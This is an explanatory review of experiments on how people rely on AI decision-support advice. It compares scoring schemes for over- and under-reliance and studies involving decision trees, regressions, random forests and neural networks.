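# Reliance on AI decision support: what experiments find for decision trees, support vector machines, random forests and neural networks

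## What reliance means, how it is measured, and the models involved

In AI decision support, a computer model makes a recommendation and a person makes the decision. For example, a radiologist might see a suggested diagnosis next to a scan, or a loan officer might see an applicant's predicted chance of default. The person can overrule the model but often fails to catch its mistakes, even though catching them is the usual reason given for keeping a person involved. Researchers call it over-reliance when people follow wrong advice. People also sometimes reject correct advice, which is called under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

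Most of the models in these experiments are classifiers, which are programs that learn from past cases with known answers and then sort new cases into categories, such as genuine and fake reviews. Some classifiers are much easier to follow than others. A small decision tree fits on an index card, while a large neural network contains more numbers than anyone could read in a lifetime. People may reasonably be expected to rely more sensibly on a model they can follow, but this is hard to test because experiments with trees and experiments with networks usually also differ in the task, the accuracy of the advice, the interface and the participants. A more basic problem is that researchers do not all count over-reliance in the same way, so two published rates can differ even when the behaviour is identical.

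### How the models reach a prediction

A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. If a lender wants to predict whether an applicant will repay, the first question might be whether she has missed a payment in the past year and, if she has, the next might be whether she has held her job for more than two years. Each answer leads to another question or to an endpoint, and the prediction is the most common outcome among the training cases that reached the same endpoint. A tree of five or six questions is easy to follow. A tree with thousands of endpoints is too big to understand as a whole, although the path for one applicant may still be short enough to read.

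Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total $s$ into a probability with an S-shaped curve, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose a model predicts whether a loan applicant will repay, using $s = -1 + 0.5 \times$ (years in the job) $- 0.8 \times$ (missed payments). An applicant with six years in the job and one missed payment gets $s = 1.2$, which means a 77% chance of repaying. A person can work this out on a calculator with two inputs, but nobody would do the same kind of arithmetic for five thousand.

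A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training cases on either side, with some tolerance for cases that fall on the wrong side. In its linear form, the prediction again depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, with one class predicted if the sum is above zero and the other if it is below. This form is about as easy to follow as a logistic regression with the same inputs, which for text usually means one input for every distinct word. Other versions use a kernel, a function that scores how similar two cases are, to compare a new case with a stored set of training cases. They then add up the weighted similarities, a calculation few people could trace by hand.

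A random forest consists of many decision trees, often several hundred. Training grows each tree on a different random sample of the data and allows it only a random selection of the inputs at each question, so that the trees make different mistakes. The forest's prediction is their majority vote or average. Gradient-boosted trees are also a large collection, but training grows them in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. The prediction is the sum of all the trees. Although a reader can follow any one tree in either collection, doing so doesn't help much because no single tree settles the prediction, and a tree from the middle of a boosted sequence means very little on its own.

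A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A convolutional network, the usual choice for images in these experiments, slides small grids of weights across the picture. Its early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, later layers combine these into larger shapes, and the last layer turns the result into a score for each category. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time, such as a word, and after each item updates a list of numbers that summarises the sequence so far. It uses this summary to make its prediction. A transformer processes the words of a text together. For each word, it computes how much weight to give to each of the others, combines their representations accordingly, and repeats this over many layers. Networks of all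 three designs commonly contain millions of weights, and large transformers contain many billions, so a person can understand how the calculation works but cannot carry it out for even one case.

A model is transparent if the user can see and follow its full calculation, and opaque if the calculation is hidden or too large to follow. Simulatability is a related property: a person's ability to work out what the model will output for a given input. All three depend on the model's size and how it is displayed, as well as its family. For example, a regression with two inputs is opaque to a user who sees only its output.

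When a model is too large to show in full, designers often show a feature attribution, an explanation of how much each input pushed the prediction and in which direction. In the lending example, the attribution is exact and needs no extra calculation. The six years in the job pushed the total up by 3, and the missed payment pushed it down by 0.8. For an opaque model, software has to estimate these effects. LIME, a common tool, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records how the prediction shifts, and fits a small weighted sum to the results. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used LIME to highlight the words in hotel reviews that had swayed a support vector machine, with the direction and rough size of each word's effect. Such a display summarizes the calculation and can mislead. A prediction can be correct while its explanation is wrong,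 and the other way round, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

### Reliance and trust

Reliance is behavior that an experimenter can observe directly, whereas trust is an attitude, usually measured with a questionnaire. Schemmer and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bank customer, who may distrust an adviser but still conclude that the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but decide that a particular suggestion is bad. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) argues that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision.

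*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' scores on a scale of trust and belief intention with their behaviour. The scores correlated with following the AI's recommendation at $r = 0.425$, accounting for about 18% of the variation between people, and with using the AI's explanations at $r = 0.26$, accounting for about 7%. A trust questionnaire therefore gives some information about behaviour but leaves most of it unexplained. Because the study measured whether people followed the advice, right or wrong, even a perfect correlation would not show whether those with high scores followed it at the right moments.

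Researchers agree less about what makes reliance appropriate. The case-by-case definition (follow right advice, reject wrong advice) assumes that a person can tell the two apart. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person might learn to spot, from random ones. If all of a model's errors were random, a person would do best to always follow the model if it were more accurate than they were and never follow it if it were less accurate, so there would be no case-by-case skill to measure. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) partly reflect this in their definition, under which people should rely on a system in situations where it is more accurate than humans. Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the conventional definition is binary, and compare people with a rational benchmark instead.

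### One answer or two

Experiments use one of two designs. In a one-stage design, the participant sees the case and the advice together and gives one answer. In a two-stage design, the participant answers alone, sees the advice, and then answers again. The two-stage design comes from older psychological research on how people take advice from other people, in which the decision-maker is the "judge" and the person giving advice is the "advisor".

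The first answer is useful because the final answer alone doesn't show whether the advice changed the participant's mind. If she ends up agreeing with a wrong recommendation, she may have switched from the right answer, or she may have held the wrong answer all along. A one-stage experiment cannot distinguish these cases. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) add that even a two-stage experiment cannot always show whether a person relied on the advice or on her own judgment, because her first answer may already match the advice.

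Schoeffer and colleagues note two problems with asking participants to answer before they see the advice. Many real decisions include no unaided first attempt, and people may anchor on an answer once they have committed to it. They also re-plotted a 2022 image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues that had used both designs. Participants followed the advice less often, and were less accurate, when they had to answer alone first. The design therefore affects the reliance it is meant to measure. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used two or more stages and four used one (two studies used both).

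### Three ways of scoring the same answers

A person's first answer, the AI's recommendation and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. Raees and Papangelis sort the literature by how researchers use these patterns.

In the traditional view, following wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance, whatever the person's first answer was. Ten of the 22 studies score reliance this way. The method works for both designs and matches what most people would mean by the two terms.

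The appropriateness view, also used by ten studies, comes from Schemmer and colleagues and counts only the cases where the first answer and the advice disagree. They give two reasons for dropping the rest. If person and model agree from the start and the answer doesn't change, there is no way to see which of the two the person relied on. If both start out wrong and the person somehow arrives at the right answer, something useful has happened, but it is collaboration more than reliance. That leaves four outcomes and two scores. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the advice right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the reverse:

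$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to the right advice}}{\text{cases with first answer wrong, advice right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept}}{\text{cases with first answer right, advice wrong}}$$

Both run from 0 to 1. A person with perfect judgment about the advice scores 1 on both. Someone who always gives in scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who never budges scores the opposite, which is why a single one of the two figures is nearly useless. (Readers who look up the formulas in the 2026 review should know that its appendix prints the same sum above and below the line for RSR, which would make it 1 for everybody. The version here is the original one.)

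The dominance view, used in two of the studies, keeps all eight patterns and sorts them by whether the technology's influence on the person was helpful or harmful. *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) introduced this view and developed it on four medical case studies. It calls the harmful influence automation bias and the helpful influence algorithm appreciation. Some of its terms conflict with other usage. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" means switching from a wrong answer to correct advice, which the other two views count as a success.

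An invented example shows how much the views differ. A person and a model each judge 100 cases with two possible answers. Both are right in 58 cases and both are wrong in 8. Only the model is right in 22, and only the person is right in 12. Alone, the model is therefore right in 80% of cases and the person in 70%. After seeing the model's advice, the person switches in 11 of the 22 cases where only the model was right, keeps their first answer in 9 of the 12 where only they were right, and changes no answers where the two agree.

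| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 58 | appropriate | not scored | beneficial reliance |
| right | right | wrong | 0 | under-reliance | not scored | detrimental under-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 8 | over-reliance | not scored | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | 0 | appropriate | not scored | beneficial under-reliance |
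| wrong | right | right | 11 | appropriate | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 11 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 9 | appropriate | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 3 | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |

RAIR is 11/22, or 0.50, and RSR is 9/12, or 0.75. The final answers are right in 58 + 11 + 9 = 78 cases, eight more than the person alone and two fewer than the model alone. The result therefore falls short of complementarity, in which person and model together do better than either does alone.

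How much this person over-relies depends on the measure. By the traditional measure, the person ended up agreeing with 11 of the 20 wrong recommendations. The appropriateness measure includes only the 12 wrong recommendations for which the person had the right answer to begin with, and the person gave up that answer in 3 of them. The appendix of the 2026 review has a third measure, which divides by all 34 cases of initial disagreement.

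| Way of counting | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 11 of 20 (55%) | 11 of 80 (14%) |
| Appropriateness | 3 of 12 (25%) | 11 of 22 (50%) |
| Appendix of Raees and Papangelis | 3 of 34 (9%) | 11 of 34 (32%) |

The over-reliance rates for these same 100 decisions differ by a factor of six across the three counts. By the traditional count, this person believes the model too readily, but by the other two they stick to their own judgement too often. A study that reports 25% over-reliance with a decision tree and another that reports 55% with a neural network may have observed the same behaviour.

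Over-reliance rates can be hard to compare even when their denominator is known. Suppose a weaker judge works with the same model and starts out right in only 4 of the 20 cases where the model errs. She keeps three of those four right answers, so her RSR is also 0.75. But she ends up agreeing with the model in 17 of its 20 errors, which makes her traditional over-reliance rate 85%, compared with 55% for the first judge. She resists bad advice equally well but knows less about the task. Differences in skill between two groups of participants, or in one group's skill on two tasks, will produce gaps like this even when the type of model has no effect.

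The appropriateness scores avoid that problem but have others. They rest on few observations. At the rates in the example, each participant in an experiment with 16 cases would have about two in which they were right and the AI was wrong, and a participant with none has no RSR. The person's own mistakes also determine which cases count towards RAIR, so an expert may be scored on harder cases than a novice. Tasks with more than two possible answers add another problem, because someone can reject wrong advice and still be wrong.

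*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group behind the dominance view, includes a ratio that divides the odds of detrimental over-reliance by the odds of beneficial self-reliance. In the example, this is (3/97) ÷ (9/91), or about 0.31, which is below 1 because the person kept right answers three times as often as she gave them up. The corresponding ratio for keeping wrong answers as against giving them up is exactly 1, since she did each 11 times. On this scheme, too, bad advice does less damage than one would infer from the 55%.

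Many studies also report two simpler figures. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the advice (80% in the example), and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the advice (14 of 34, or 41%). Neither accounts for whether the person or the advice was right. Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies with 330 practitioners and over 15,000 decisions, and found agreement of up to 81% but large differences in how much the advice affected the quality of decisions.

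For numerical answers, such as a sales forecast, researchers use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first answer}|}$$

Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 110 has moved 10 of the 40 units towards the advice, so their weight of advice is 0.25. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it. This formula follows Campagner and colleagues. The appendix of the 2026 review inverts it, which would give 4 in this example and a division by zero for anyone who ignored the advice. Like the agreement fraction, the weight of advice doesn't measure the quality of the advice, so a weight of 1 is desirable only if the advice was good.

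### More reliance is not the same as better decisions

Schoeffer and colleagues use arithmetic to show that a rise in accuracy does not necessarily mean people are relying on a model more sensibly. Their result applies to any binary task and any model that beats chance.

In a simple example, a person receives ten recommendations, seven right and three wrong, and follows seven of them. If she follows the seven right ones and overrides the three wrong ones, she scores 100%. For each wrong recommendation she follows, she also overrides a right one, so she makes two fewer correct decisions. Her score can be 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%, even though the accuracy of the advice and the amount of reliance stay the same. If she could not tell right advice from wrong at all, she would on average follow 70% of each kind, and her expected accuracy would be $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3$, or 58%.

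Opposite behaviour can also produce the same accuracy. In one of their hypothetical cases, people follow half of the recommendations of a model that is 70% accurate, cannot tell good ones from bad, and score 50%. One type of explanation reduces the share they follow to 30%, all of it correct advice, and accuracy rises to 60%. Another raises the share to 90%, with every remaining override a mistake, and accuracy also rises to 60%. An experimenter who recorded only accuracy would rate the two explanations equally, even though people became as discerning as possible for that level of reliance with the first and stopped checking the advice with the second.

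So a person beats the model only by overriding more wrong recommendations than right ones. The person in the 100-case example overrode 9 wrong and 11 right, which accounts for her two-point shortfall. Someone who followed 80% of the advice at random would have expected 68% correct, ten points below her score, so she had some ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, but not enough to beat a model that is right 80% of the time. A more accurate model leaves less room for useful overrides. With a model that is 90% accurate, anyone who follows fewer than 80% of its recommendations is certain to do worse than the model alone, however well they choose their overrides.

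Schoeffer and colleagues use "over-reliance" in another sense, to mean following a larger share of the advice than the share that is right. By that standard, the person in the example neither over-relies nor under-relies, because she followed 80% of the recommendations of a model that is 80% accurate. The 11 wrong recommendations she followed and the 11 right ones she rejected cancel out. This is a sensible way to describe how much a person relies, but it should not go in the same column as the other three rates.

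A person who follows seven of the ten recommendations at random still has an 18.3% chance of outscoring the model, so a small experiment can show apparent complementarity even when participants cannot tell right advice from wrong. Real participants have sometimes shown about as little discernment. In a 2021 experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan, re-plotted by Schoeffer and colleagues, participants followed about 86% to 88% of the recommendations of a model that was about 67% accurate, but their own decisions were only about 61% accurate. With one type of explanation, 10.0% of all cases were overrides of correct advice and only 4.1% were overrides of wrong advice, which suggests that overriding the model made the decisions worse.

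The practical remedy is to report behaviour separately for right and wrong advice, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does. Adding natural-language explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the paper warns against reading this gain as improved discernment. Participants corrected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong recommendations. A general rise in following advice will lift the overall score whenever the advice is right more often than wrong.

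### What the 22 studies used

Raees and Papangelis searched for peer-reviewed experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and kept 22 of 729 search results. The experiments were fairly large, averaging about 309 participants. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their experience. More studies reported over-reliance (13) than under-reliance (8).

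Fifteen of the studies used a real AI system, and seven used a simulated one, in which the experimenters wrote or selected the advice themselves and presented it as a model's output. Simulation lets experimenters control precisely when the advice is wrong, but it seriously limits what a study can show about model type. Simulated advice doesn't come from any model family, and its errors fall where the experimenters put them rather than where a decision tree or neural network would have made them.

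The review's list of models covers 12 studies. Two used support vector machines, three used regressions (logistic, linear or ordinary least squares), two used gradient boosting, two used convolutional networks, and three used transformers, including the language models BERT and RoBERTa. The list contains no single decision tree, random forest or recurrent network. It doesn't identify the model behind several of the real systems, so one of these may be among them, but evidence on decision trees, the easiest model to follow, has to come from elsewhere. Each of the 12 studies appears under only one kind of model, and the list includes no comparison of two kinds with the same participants, or even with the same task and display. Comparing the studies' rates by model would therefore mostly compare different tasks, which involved materials such as hotel reviews, loan applications and bird photographs.

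## Decision trees, regressions, forests and networks compared side by side

A few experiments outside the review by Raees and Papangelis used a single design to compare how people respond to trees, regressions, forests and networks. They tested whether people could work out what a model would predict, or asked them how good its explanation seemed. Neither task measures reliance. Someone who can follow a model's calculation has a better chance of catching a mistake in it, but may not check, or may follow every step without noticing that the conclusion is wrong.

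### Working out what a model will predict

In the largest of these experiments, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online and gave each of them a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. Participants first ran each model by hand on one set of inputs and reported its yes-or-no answer, a direct test of simulatability. They then saw the same inputs with one number slightly changed and had to say what the model would answer. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried.

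The researchers made up the data so that nobody could draw on outside knowledge. The inputs were letters with numeric values, such as a = −85 and b = −17, and the four datasets had between two and five inputs. The data were simple enough for every model to classify all the test cases correctly, so the models did not differ in accuracy, which is rare in this field. But because no participant saw a model make a mistake, the experiment could not have measured over-reliance.

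Participants saw the tree as a flowchart. For the regression, they filled in a worksheet, multiplying each input by its weight, adding up the results and pasting the last step (the S-shaped curve) into a search engine. For the network, they repeated this worksheet for every unit, with one page per layer. The paper describes a single hidden layer (between the inputs and the output) with three units, but the worksheet it reproduces has two rounds of three. For the second question, participants could see the numbers they had already filled in but got no blank worksheet for another run.

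| Model | Ran the model correctly | Correct after the small change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 of 930 (77%) | 719 of 930 (77%) | 594 of 930 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 of 930 (64%) | 579 of 930 (62%) | 425 of 930 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 of 930 (60%) | 499 of 930 (54%) | 337 of 930 (36%) |

Guessing would score 50% in each of the first two columns and 25% in the last. People did much better with the tree than with either of the other models. The regression and the network were about equally hard to run, since the four-point gap between them could easily be due to chance, but people did worse with the network when they had to reason about a change without redoing the arithmetic.

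The paper's example shows why. With the inputs above, every unit in the network's second layer outputs zero, so the final answer depends only on a fixed constant and is "no". Changing a from −85 to −89 leaves all three units at zero, so the answer stays the same. Someone who understood the network could see this without recalculating anything, but they would have to know what to look for and find it in a page of multiplications.

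Slack and colleagues conclude that people could not answer the second question for networks any better than by guessing. This conclusion depends on a strict statistical correction. They multiplied every p-value by 28 to account for the number of tests they considered, which gave 0.78. Without the correction, the p-value would be about 0.03, so "barely better than guessing" is a fairer description.

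They also tried to measure difficulty on a scale that applies to any model, by counting the operations a computer performs to reach a prediction. A tree needs three operations at each question (fetching a value, checking whether this is an endpoint, and making the comparison) and two more at the endpoint. In their example, one input reaches an endpoint after five questions, or 17 operations, while another input to the same tree takes ten questions, or 32 operations. For a regression or a network, the count is the same for every input.

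Participants took longer when a model required more operations, whether it was a tree, a regression or a network, and some spent over half an hour running a network. Accuracy fell with more operations only for trees, and regressions and networks showed no clear trend. Participants consistently failed with the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, but the experiment included no tree or regression with that many. The operation counts for regressions and networks did not overlap. The poor results with networks could therefore come from the number of operations as much as from the type of model.

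The way the models were displayed may also have affected the results. Slack and colleagues say in a workshop version of the paper that they wanted to vary only the model, but they showed the tree as a diagram that needed no arithmetic, and the regression and the network as worksheets. They suggest that the similar worksheets may explain why people found those two models equally hard to run. The safest conclusion is that people can follow a short flowchart more reliably than a long sum.

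Transparent models had no such advantage in *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022), which used real data and two surveys of 168 participants each. Participants in one survey worked in education and used models that predicted whether Portuguese students would fail their final year of high school. Those in the other worked in real estate and used models that predicted whether houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. The transparent models were a decision tree and a linear regression, which is a weighted sum without the S-shaped curve of logistic regression. The opaque model was a random forest, which some participants saw with SHAP, a common feature attribution method, and others saw without it. The models had similar accuracy, from 82% to 87% for the students and from 86% to 89% for the houses.

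Each participant worked with one transparent model and one version of the forest, in random order, and predicted how each would classify a given student or house. Performance did not differ significantly between transparent and opaque models in either survey (p = 0.296 in both). Since each person made only one prediction per model, the surveys could easily have missed a modest difference.

The comparison also averages over models that gave different results. In the housing survey, people predicted the forest's output less accurately than the tree's when they had no attributions (p < 0.001), but at least as accurately when they had them. The regression was also harder to predict than the tree (p = 0.002). In the education survey, the forest without attributions was the easiest to predict, although its lead over the tree could be chance (p = 0.10). Opaque models were as easy to predict as transparent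 ones on average, but that average would badly mislead a designer choosing between a tree and a forest without attributions for the housing task.

Two features of Bell and colleagues' surveys help explain why the tree lost the clear lead it had in Slack and colleagues' study. All participants, including those given the forest without an explanation, saw how important each input was to the model overall, so even the opaque model was partly transparent. The inputs were also meaningful, so a teacher who reads that a student had poor first-year grades can guess that a sensible model will predict failure without looking at the model. She could not make that guess if the inputs were named a and b.

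This shortcut makes it hard to draw conclusions about reliance. A person who predicts a model's output by asking what she would conclude herself will be right when she and the model agree and wrong when they disagree. But she can only usefully overrule the model when they disagree.

Bell and colleagues also asked participants which input mattered most to the model overall, and the tree did worst in both surveys. In the housing survey, 71 of the 84 people who worked with the regression chose the house's grade, as did 75 of the 88 who had the forest with attributions. The 76 answers for the tree were split, with 30, 24 and 20 going to three different inputs. Many people chose the input at the top of the diagram or at one of its ends, even though their instructions included how important each input was.

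The mistake is understandable, since every case does pass through the top question. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the task was also confusing, because it presented a single student or house and then asked about the model as a whole. Still, the result is a useful warning that a tree's flowchart can give a wrong impression of what drives the model in general, even though it makes one case easy to trace, which is what Slack and colleagues tested.

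### How explainable the models seem

Textbooks and review articles often rank models by how easy they are to explain. Linear regression usually comes first, followed by decision trees, support vector machines, ensembles such as random forests, and deep neural networks. Accuracy supposedly runs in the opposite order, so a designer has to trade one for the other. In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) tested this ranking with medical students.

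All five kinds of model were trained on two medical tasks, detecting heart disease from 13 measurements per patient in the records of 303 people and detecting brain tumours in a set of 3,762 scans. The decision trees were five or six questions deep, the forests had 100 trees, and the support vector machines used a radial kernel rather than a linear one. The networks had eight hidden layers for the heart data and were convolutional, with 13 hidden layers, for the scans.

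The researchers measured accuracy by repeatedly training each model on fourteen fifteenths of the data and testing it on the rest. To measure explainability, they asked students to imagine being a physician who could not hand the case to anyone else. For each model, the students saw whatever picture of its reasoning the model could naturally provide and rated how good an explanation it was from 1 to 7. One hundred students rated the heart models and 101 rated the brain models, all without knowing how accurate the models were.

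| Model | Heart: accuracy | Heart: median rating | Brain: accuracy | Brain: median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63% | 4 | 44% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 74% | 6 | 58% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82% | 3.5 | 66% | 3 |
| Random forest | 78% | 5 | 66% | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 84% | 2 | 89% | 2 |

The ratings form three groups and don't follow the textbook order. The decision tree and random forest share first place, linear regression and the support vector machine share the middle, and the neural network is last. The textbook order puts linear regression first and the random forest fourth.

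The forest moved up the ranking because students did not see all 100 of its trees, and Herm and colleagues accept that this made it look more explainable than it is. In effect, the students rated a tree diagram twice, once for the decision tree and once for the forest. The network's low score is also partly an artefact, because there is no natural way to picture a network's reasoning and the students had nothing to rate.

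The similar scores for the regression and the support vector machine are harder to explain. Herm and colleagues point out that both can present a weight for each input. This is true of a linear support vector machine, but the one in their experiment used a radial kernel, which does not produce a single weight per input, so the explanation fits it rather poorly.

A more serious worry is that the students could rate an explanation highly even when the model behind it was useless. No tumour appeared in 2,079 of the brain scans, so a program that always answered "no tumour" would be right 55% of the time. Linear regression was right only 44% of the time, yet the students gave its explanation the same median rating as that of the support vector machine, which was right 66% of the time. Nobody asked the students to judge whether the predictions were correct, and ratings of this kind don't show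 that they could have.

A second experiment by the same researchers suggests that ratings depend heavily on how predictions are presented. They showed 98 participants the convolutional network's predictions for brain scans with different explanations. With no explanation, the network received a median rating of 2, as before. Highlighting the areas of the scan that had counted towards the prediction raised this to 6, as did showing similar scans with the network's predictions for them. A general map of the areas the network tends to use raised it only to 3. The network is supposedly the least explainable model, but its best rating equals the decision tree's on the heart data.

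An earlier paper from the same group, Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021), also titled *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, compared five algorithms on four datasets. The datasets covered high and low stakes, and included both categories and numbers to predict. The paper also found that the trade-off was much less gradual than the one assumed in textbooks, and that it varied with the application. Herm and colleagues report that their averaged results mirror this pattern. It has therefore held up on new data, but the same researchers did both studies.

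Bell and colleagues' participants rated how confusing they found each model, and their answers also count against regression. In the education survey, 41 of the 77 people who used the linear regression scored as confused, compared with 22 of 83 for the decision tree, 35 of 91 for the forest with attributions and 14 of 69 for the forest without them. The unexplained forest probably confused the fewest people because it gave them the least to read. Across both surveys, people found the transparent models more confusing than the opaque ones, and the difference was significant each time. (The paper's discussion says that none of its four measures separated the two groups of models, which its own statistics contradict.)

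Regression does worse in all three experiments than its reputation would suggest. A weighted sum is about as transparent as a model can be to a statistician, but people who rarely read coefficients may get little from seeing them, so transparency depends on the user as well as the formula. Herm and colleagues suggest a lack of prior knowledge as one reason for the low ratings in their study.

### Explanations and warnings from decision trees

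A decision tree's answer can be explained by listing the conditions that led to it, or the conditions that the case would have had to meet for a different answer. *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) tested both kinds of explanation in a controlled study with over 200 participants, who saw examples of a system's behavior and then answered questions about how it worked.

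Lim and colleagues found that explaining why the system behaved as it did improved people's understanding and increased their trust in it. Explaining why it did not behave differently led to lower understanding, although they describe performance as adequate. The study did not test whether participants would reject the system's bad advice.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, measured what people do with advice. They trained a random forest to predict whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, and it was right 80% of the time. They then used a decision tree in an unusual way, training it on the same people to predict whether the forest would be right or wrong about them. The tree was meant to find the kinds of people the forest tends to be wrong about.

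The tree was ten questions deep, with 517 nodes (questions and endpoints together), and was only 66% accurate. The researchers decided that showing it, or even one path through it, would overwhelm people. They used its endpoints to sort individuals into groups and displayed the forest's accuracy for the relevant group. A participant might read that the forest was right 80% of the time overall and 82.5% of the time for similar individuals.

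After ten practice cases, each of the 272 participants judged the incomes of 40 people, with a bonus on offer. They made one decision per case (a one-stage design) and found out after each decision whether they had been right. One group worked without AI. The other four saw the random forest's prediction alone, with a statement that it was right 80% of the time, with the forest's confidence in that particular prediction, or with its accuracy for similar individuals.

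Eight of the 40 predictions were wrong. The researchers chose these eight so that the extra information gave fair warning in half of them, with a confidence or group accuracy below 80%, and false reassurance in the other half. This let them see what happens when a warning system fails.

The paper reports statistical coefficients, which the table converts into approximate rates for a participant aged 37, the average age in the study, who got eight of the ten practice cases right. The table uses the traditional measure of over-reliance, the share of all wrong recommendations that participants followed.

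| Shown with the prediction | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Wrong advice with a fair warning | Wrong advice with false reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 93% | 73% | 61% | 85% |
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 95% | 78% | 69% | 88% |
| Confidence in this prediction | 97% | 72% | 49% | 94% |
| Accuracy for similar individuals | 97% | 69% | 47% | 91% |

(In the last two columns, the labels describe the case. The first two groups judged the same cases but did not see the warning or the reassurance.)

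People paid attention to the extra number. When it correctly indicated that the advice might be wrong, they followed wrong advice about half the time instead of about 60%. When it was falsely reassuring, they followed wrong advice more often than people who had only the prediction. The two effects largely cancelled out, and over-reliance stayed at around 70% overall, with no significant difference between the groups. That figure includes an unknown number of mistakes that people would have made unaided.

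Accuracy rose from 78.0% without AI to 79.0% with the forest's prediction alone, 79.6% when people also knew its overall accuracy, 81.5% with its accuracy for similar individuals and 82.5% with confidence scores. The last two scores are higher than both the unaided group's and the forest's own 80%, which would count as complementarity, but the margins are small and the researchers recruited the unaided group separately. Most of the gain came from people following correct advice more often.

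Behzad and colleagues interpret their results as showing a slight advantage for the tree-based information over plain confidence scores. The evidence for this is thin, because the differences in compliance between those two groups were not significant and the group with confidence scores had the higher accuracy. Confidence scores are also much easier to produce, since the forest supplies them without a second model.

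A better or worse warning system would change the balance between good and bad effects, because the researchers fixed the share of misleading cases at half of all errors. If the tree had caught more of the forest's mistakes, over-reliance should have fallen further. The experiment therefore gives a good idea of how people react to warnings, but a poor estimate of how much they would gain in practice.

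The study also provides little evidence on whether people rely differently on trees and forests, because the forest gave all the advice and no participant saw the tree. Although the groups differed in how well they used the advice, they did not differ significantly in how well they said they knew how the AI made its suggestions.

### From understanding to reliance

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a randomised experiment with different participants for each type of explanation. Examples of similar cases seemed to make a model's predictions easier to interpret, but participants who saw them also relied more on incorrect recommendations. Examples of similar scans were one of the two most popular types of explanation in Herm and colleagues' second experiment, so a designer who chose the best-rated display could end up with users who overlook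 more of the model's mistakes.

This makes it risky to infer that people would rely more appropriately on a tree than on a network just because the tree did well in Slack and colleagues' study or medical students rated it highly. Testing this would require an experiment that gives people advice from several kinds of model and counts how often they follow correct and incorrect advice. A limited literature search found no such experiment.

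Comparing models is difficult partly because they make different mistakes. If a tree and a network advise on the same 40 cases, the tree may make obvious errors while the network makes subtle ones. People would then over-rely on the network even if they ignored the type of model. Researchers could avoid this by using only cases on which both models give the same prediction, but participants would then be responding only to the display.

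*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) is the closest available test. It varied the number of inputs and how much of the model's calculation people could see. People were no more likely to follow a clear model with a few inputs than a black box with many.

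## The same model shown openly or hidden

The best-known argument for transparent models concerns decisions that can seriously harm people, in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to using an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. She expects this to perpetuate bad practices and thinks it could cause catastrophic harm to society, so she proposes building interpretable models instead. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal as a rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. This rule would probably keep most black boxes out of high-stakes work.

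The rule concerns which model to deploy. When a person makes the final decision, we might also expect them to catch more of the model's mistakes if they can see its calculation. A fair test of this has to keep the predictions the same and change only what people see.

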